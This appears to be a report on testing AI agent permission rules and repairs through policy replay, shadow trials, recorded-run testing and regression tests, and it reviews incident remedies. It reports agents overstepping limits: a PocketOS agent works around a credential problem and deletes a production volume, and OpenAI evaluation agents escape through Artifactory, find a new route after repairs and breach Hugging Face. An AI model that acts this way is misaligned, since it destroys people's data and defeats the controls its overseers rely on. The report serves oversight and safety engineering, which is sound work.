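- Denial costs 111 × 1 hour = 111 hours and stops all 9 harmful actions.
- Approval costs 120 × 5 minutes = 10 hours. If the approvers recognise 6 of the 9 harmful actions, 3 go ahead.

Denial therefore takes 101 more hours and stops three more harmful actions. It is worthwhile if an incident does more harm than losing about 34 hours of work. The company could reasonably require approval for resizing, since a few slow minutes on a server pool may do less harm than that, and deny deletions, since losing a production database will usually do far more. It should also check how carefully people review requests, because 111 of the 120 should be approved and approvers may stop reading them.

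### What the agent would have done instead

The replay shows that the rule would have stopped nine harmful requests, but this may not have prevented nine incidents, because the agent would have responded to each denial.

The scaling agent might have fetched a fresh reading and seen that the pool was too busy to shrink. It might also have looked for another way to shrink the pool, much as the PocketOS agent worked around its credential problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that after a block Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The company's description is plausible, but an operator would need to test how its own agent responds to a block.

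The estimated delay from a wrong denial is uncertain for the same reason. If the agent can fetch a new reading and repeat a harmless request, a wrong denial delays the work by a few seconds instead of an hour.

A denial also makes the rest of the recorded run unreliable. Suppose an agent deleted a storage volume and then created a new one with the same name. If a new rule denies the deletion, the name stays in use and the creation would fail. A replay that checks each request separately would still report the creation as allowed. Its results are most reliable up to the first changed decision in each run.

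Fatmi argues that re-evaluating a stored action shows what the engine would have decided under the new policy and facts. This is right for a single decision, but the paper acknowledges that real traces cannot show what would have happened under another policy, because past permission decisions shaped them. Fatmi therefore uses synthetic workloads, but these can show how an agent reacts to a denial only if they model that reaction correctly.

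Loosening a rule is even harder to test on past actions. If a proposed policy would allow 200 requests that the old one denied, the lack of incidents from those requests is not evidence that they are safe, because the engine blocked them all.

### Rare events, old workloads and the last incident

Twelve incidents are too few to measure the catch rate precisely. If future incidents resemble these, the 95% interval for a rate of 9 in 12 runs from 47% to 91%. The 10,000 actions do little to narrow this interval, because only the harmful ones count towards the catch rate.

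The estimate will also be too favourable if the rule's authors studied the same 12 incidents while writing it. They could instead write the rule from the first eight incidents and test it on the last four. If it catches seven of the first eight but only two of the last four, the total is still 9 of 12, but the result on the last four suggests a catch rate nearer 50%. Even this test is weak, because with four incidents the interval runs from 15% to 85%.

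A rule can fit the last incident and still fail to prevent similar ones. For example, a rule written after the PocketOS incident that forbids deleting that one volume, by its identifier, would have blocked the deletion with no false denials, but it would not protect any other volume. Before replaying a rule, the people writing it should record what kind of failure they expect it to stop and include examples that differ from the original incident.

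Old records may also not reflect the agent's current work. A 90-day history can omit a yearly backup cleanup, and a new model may make requests that the old one never made. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) demonstrates a related danger with stored test results. The experimenters kept an archive of agent versions with their past evaluations, then extended the permission system so that, for example, revoking one grant could invalidate others that depended on it. When they selected versions for deployment by the old evaluations, 22 of 72 final versions were unsafe, compared with none when they re-evaluated the versions on updated tests.

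### Trial runs without enforcement

An operator can test a rule on current work by running it without enforcement, as in Faramesh's shadow mode. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how to do this for a single policy on its agent gateway. Existing policies still decide each request, while AWS evaluates the trial policy separately and counts how often it would have changed the decision. If satisfied, the operator can enforce the policy and later switch it back to LOG_ONLY.

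AWS treats a sustained count of zero as a sign that the policy will not block current traffic. But the count could also be zero because a misspelled resource name keeps the rule from matching anything. An operator can check for this by sending a harmless test request that should trigger the rule. AWS also warns that some evaluations may be incomplete and counts those separately.

A trial usually provides more evidence about false alarms than about prevented incidents. If the 10,000 actions in the example took a year, a two-week trial would include about five requests that the rule would deny, and there would be a 63% chance that it included no incidents.

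Rules can also interact. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), which recommends trial runs before enforcement, combines the violation scores π of several policies with the formula

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If two policies each give an action a score of 0.2, the combined score is 0.36. A third policy with the same score raises it to 0.49. If the system intervenes at 0.4, adding the third policy triggers an intervention even though its own score is low. AWS tests each trial policy alongside the active ones but not alongside other trial policies. Uber lets a reviewer replay several pending changes together.

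Operators also have to watch what happens when a new limit takes effect. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that tracks AI usage and applies limits. If an administrator enables a monthly limit of 1,000 requests for a team that has already made 1,200, the gateway can block the team immediately. New limits therefore go through a trial or a small pilot. The gateway also distinguishes between the policy an administrator has saved and the one in force, a distinction an investigator needs for a later replay.

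The agent never receives a denial during the trial, so the operator still does not know how it will respond to one. A pilot that enforces the rule on a random 10% of runs can show this. The operator should assign whole runs instead of single requests, because a denial affects everything the agent does afterwards. If the pilot goes badly, *The AAM/5C Model* recommends publishing the old rules under a new version number. Investigators can then tell the two periods apart, and revoked permits do not become valid again.

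### Running new code inside an old recording

Policy replay can test a permission rule but not a repair to the agent's tools. *Chronicle*, by Tisha Chawla and Susheem Koul of Microsoft, describes a way to test repaired code inside a recorded run. Developers mark the points where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Chronicle stores the input and output at each point. In a later test, developers choose which points run live and which return their recorded output.

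In one of the paper's cases, an agent receives an order for about $1,000 of shares, but its tool treats the amount as a number of shares and sells about $190,000 worth. To test a repair:

1. Chronicle returns the recorded model response, which contains the mistaken order.
2. The repaired tool runs live and should refuse the order.
3. The model step runs live on the tool's new answer.
4. The test checks that the tool refused.

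A test that replayed every step would also replay the original sale, so it would give the same result with or without the repair. Starting live execution at the tool avoids this. A tool that deletes infrastructure would have to run in a test environment.

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six small incidents, including a mistaken refund and the deletion of a production file. In all six, its tests failed on the faulty code and passed on both the repaired code and harmless edits. However, the researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, and they replaced the model with a program that always gives the same response. The method worked on these cases, but the results do not show how often it would reproduce a failure with a real model.

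They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", to see which ones the tests would notice:

| Outcome | Changed versions |
|---|---|
| The test noticed the change | 51 |
| The change made no difference for the recorded input | 110 |
| The change affected only details that the test ignores | 31 |

None of the 141 unnoticed changes let the recorded unsafe action through. But the 110 in the middle row show a weakness of testing with one recording. Suppose the tool refuses orders above $10,000 and someone raises the limit to $100,000. The tool still refuses the recorded $190,000 order, so the test passes, but a mistaken $50,000 order would now go through. Developers can reduce this problem by adding test inputs just above and below each limit.

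Chronicle also stops if the new code calls a replayed step more or fewer times than in the recording. It does not detect a change in the order of calls if the number of calls to each step stays the same. Running all six tests took 3.6 milliseconds, so a team could run them after every code change.

### Turning an incident into a regression test

A regression test checks that a later change has not brought back an old failure. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends testing an agent again after any change to its prompt, tools, stored knowledge or model. What has to run live depends on what changed:

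| Change | Run live | Take from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | Policy engine | Request and state snapshot |
| Tool code | Tool, in a test environment | Model response that led to the call |
| Prompt or model | Model | Task and earlier tool results |

Tests of a new prompt or model should check the AI's actions rather than its wording. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests that includes past failures and checks for broken constraints rather than identical text. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes giving a new model the recorded tool results from 50 past investigations and comparing its conclusions with the old ones.

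A tester can use recorded results only while the new model looks up the same information as the original. A better model than the one at PocketOS might query Railway to find where the volume was in use, and the tester would then need a simulated version of Railway to return the result.

A PocketOS test could contain a routine staging task, a credential that does not work, a fake token in an unrelated file and a simulated production volume. The agent fails if it tries to delete that volume. The tester should also check that the agent finishes the task or asks for help, because otherwise an agent that does nothing would pass.

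The tester also has to repeat each test many times. If a new model deletes nothing in 20 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its deletion rate is still about 14%. *CASPER* (2026) discusses a proposal to judge regressions on groups of related cases, because a single failure may not mean that a model has become worse. For PocketOS, the group could include backups, databases and firewall rules, with the task worded in several ways. If the model completes 20 runs of each of ten variants without a failure, the upper bound falls to about 1.5%, assuming the variants are similarly difficult and the runs are independent.

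Companies can draw test cases from their own incidents. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour that includes deleted code branches and attempted changes to a production database. Abdelwahab writes that Railway continuously tests its agent on real-world cases, but gives no results.

### From finding to remedy

On 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) announced that it had extended its dashboard's 48-hour undo period to deletions made through its interface.

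Another Railway customer lost a volume the same way on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. The customer asked for help in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the undo period covers only deletions made in the dashboard. Staff therefore understood the cause of the loss but treated it as documented behaviour.

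The remedy addresses the loss of data but does not stop an agent from deleting a volume and causing an outage. It also depends on someone noticing in time, since a deletion on Friday evening becomes permanent on Sunday evening. An outsider could easily test the remedy by deleting a test volume through the interface, waiting 47 hours and restoring it. The success message alone would not prove that the deletion worked. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon), a user reports that Railway confirmed deletions that never took effect. Nobody has established the cause, and the problem may be unrelated to the new undo period.

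OpenAI's remedies are broader and harder to verify. Its technical report lists many of them under "Changes made", but the text below often says that OpenAI "is developing" them:

| Remedy | Status in the company's account | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Railway: 48-hour undo through the interface | Completed | No published test |
| Railway: delayed deletion of backups | Completed | No published test |
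| Railway: clearer choice of token permissions | Announced | None yet |
| OpenAI: early July repairs to Artifactory | Completed | Agents found another route by 8 July |
| OpenAI: tighter network restrictions | Under way | No published test |
| OpenAI: wider monitoring of agents' reasoning | Partly deployed | OpenAI's retrospective claim |
| OpenAI: company-wide tool for stopping evaluations | In development | None yet |

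As the early July repairs show, completing a repair does not necessarily prevent the next incident.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This result is useful if OpenAI replayed the original activity, but the report does not explain how it tested the claim or how many false alarms the monitor produces. An alert would also have helped only if staff acted on it, and on 27 June they received one and let the evaluation continue. Under the new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This change addresses the 27 June failure more directly than another detector would.

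### Measuring improvement

An operator can track whether it is getting better at reconstruction by drawing a random sample of changes from the provider's log each quarter. For each change, someone who was not involved in it tries to recompute the permission decision, establish the effect and find the agent's trace. If 96 of 100 changes have a decision record but only 84 pass all three checks, the operator can fully reconstruct 84% of the sample. Publishing only the 96% would hide missing snapshots and traces.

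Time to reconstruct needs a defined endpoint. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack about a day after the alert of 19 July, but METR was still working out how the agents had behaved in mid-August. An operator should separately measure how long it takes to identify the credential used, establish what the change did and explain why it was proposed. The slowest cases matter as much as the median, and the operator should count unsolved cases instead of dropping them.

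To count repeat incidents, the operator has to decide what counts as the same failure. When agents escaped on 8 July, they again used Artifactory to reach the internet, but through a different flaw from the one OpenAI had just repaired. That is a repeat if the operator counts by behaviour, but not if it counts by software flaw. Counting by behaviour is more useful for judging whether the remedy solved the problem. The operator also needs to record how much work its agents did, since incidents may fall because people use the agents less.

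Small incident counts make progress hard to prove. If incidents fell from 12 one year to 6 the next with the same amount of work, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 12% of the time.

There appears to be no published evidence that replay reduces incidents. Uber describes how its simulator works but reports no change in outages. Chronicle's tests use six constructed incidents, and Fatmi and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues use synthetic actions to test permission decisions. These results are good reason to expect that replay can catch some bad changes, but they don't measure how many incidents it prevents in normal use.

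A controlled study could settle whether replay improves the rules. Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in a study with 1,053 paid testers, and reports that auto mode did at least as well on every measure. For replay, a company could randomly assign teams to review proposed rules with or without a replay report, then count incidents and wrongful denials. It would need about 39,000 actions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12 to 6 incidents per 10,000 actions, even if incidents were independent. Few operators have that many comparable actions, so several would probably have to pool their results.
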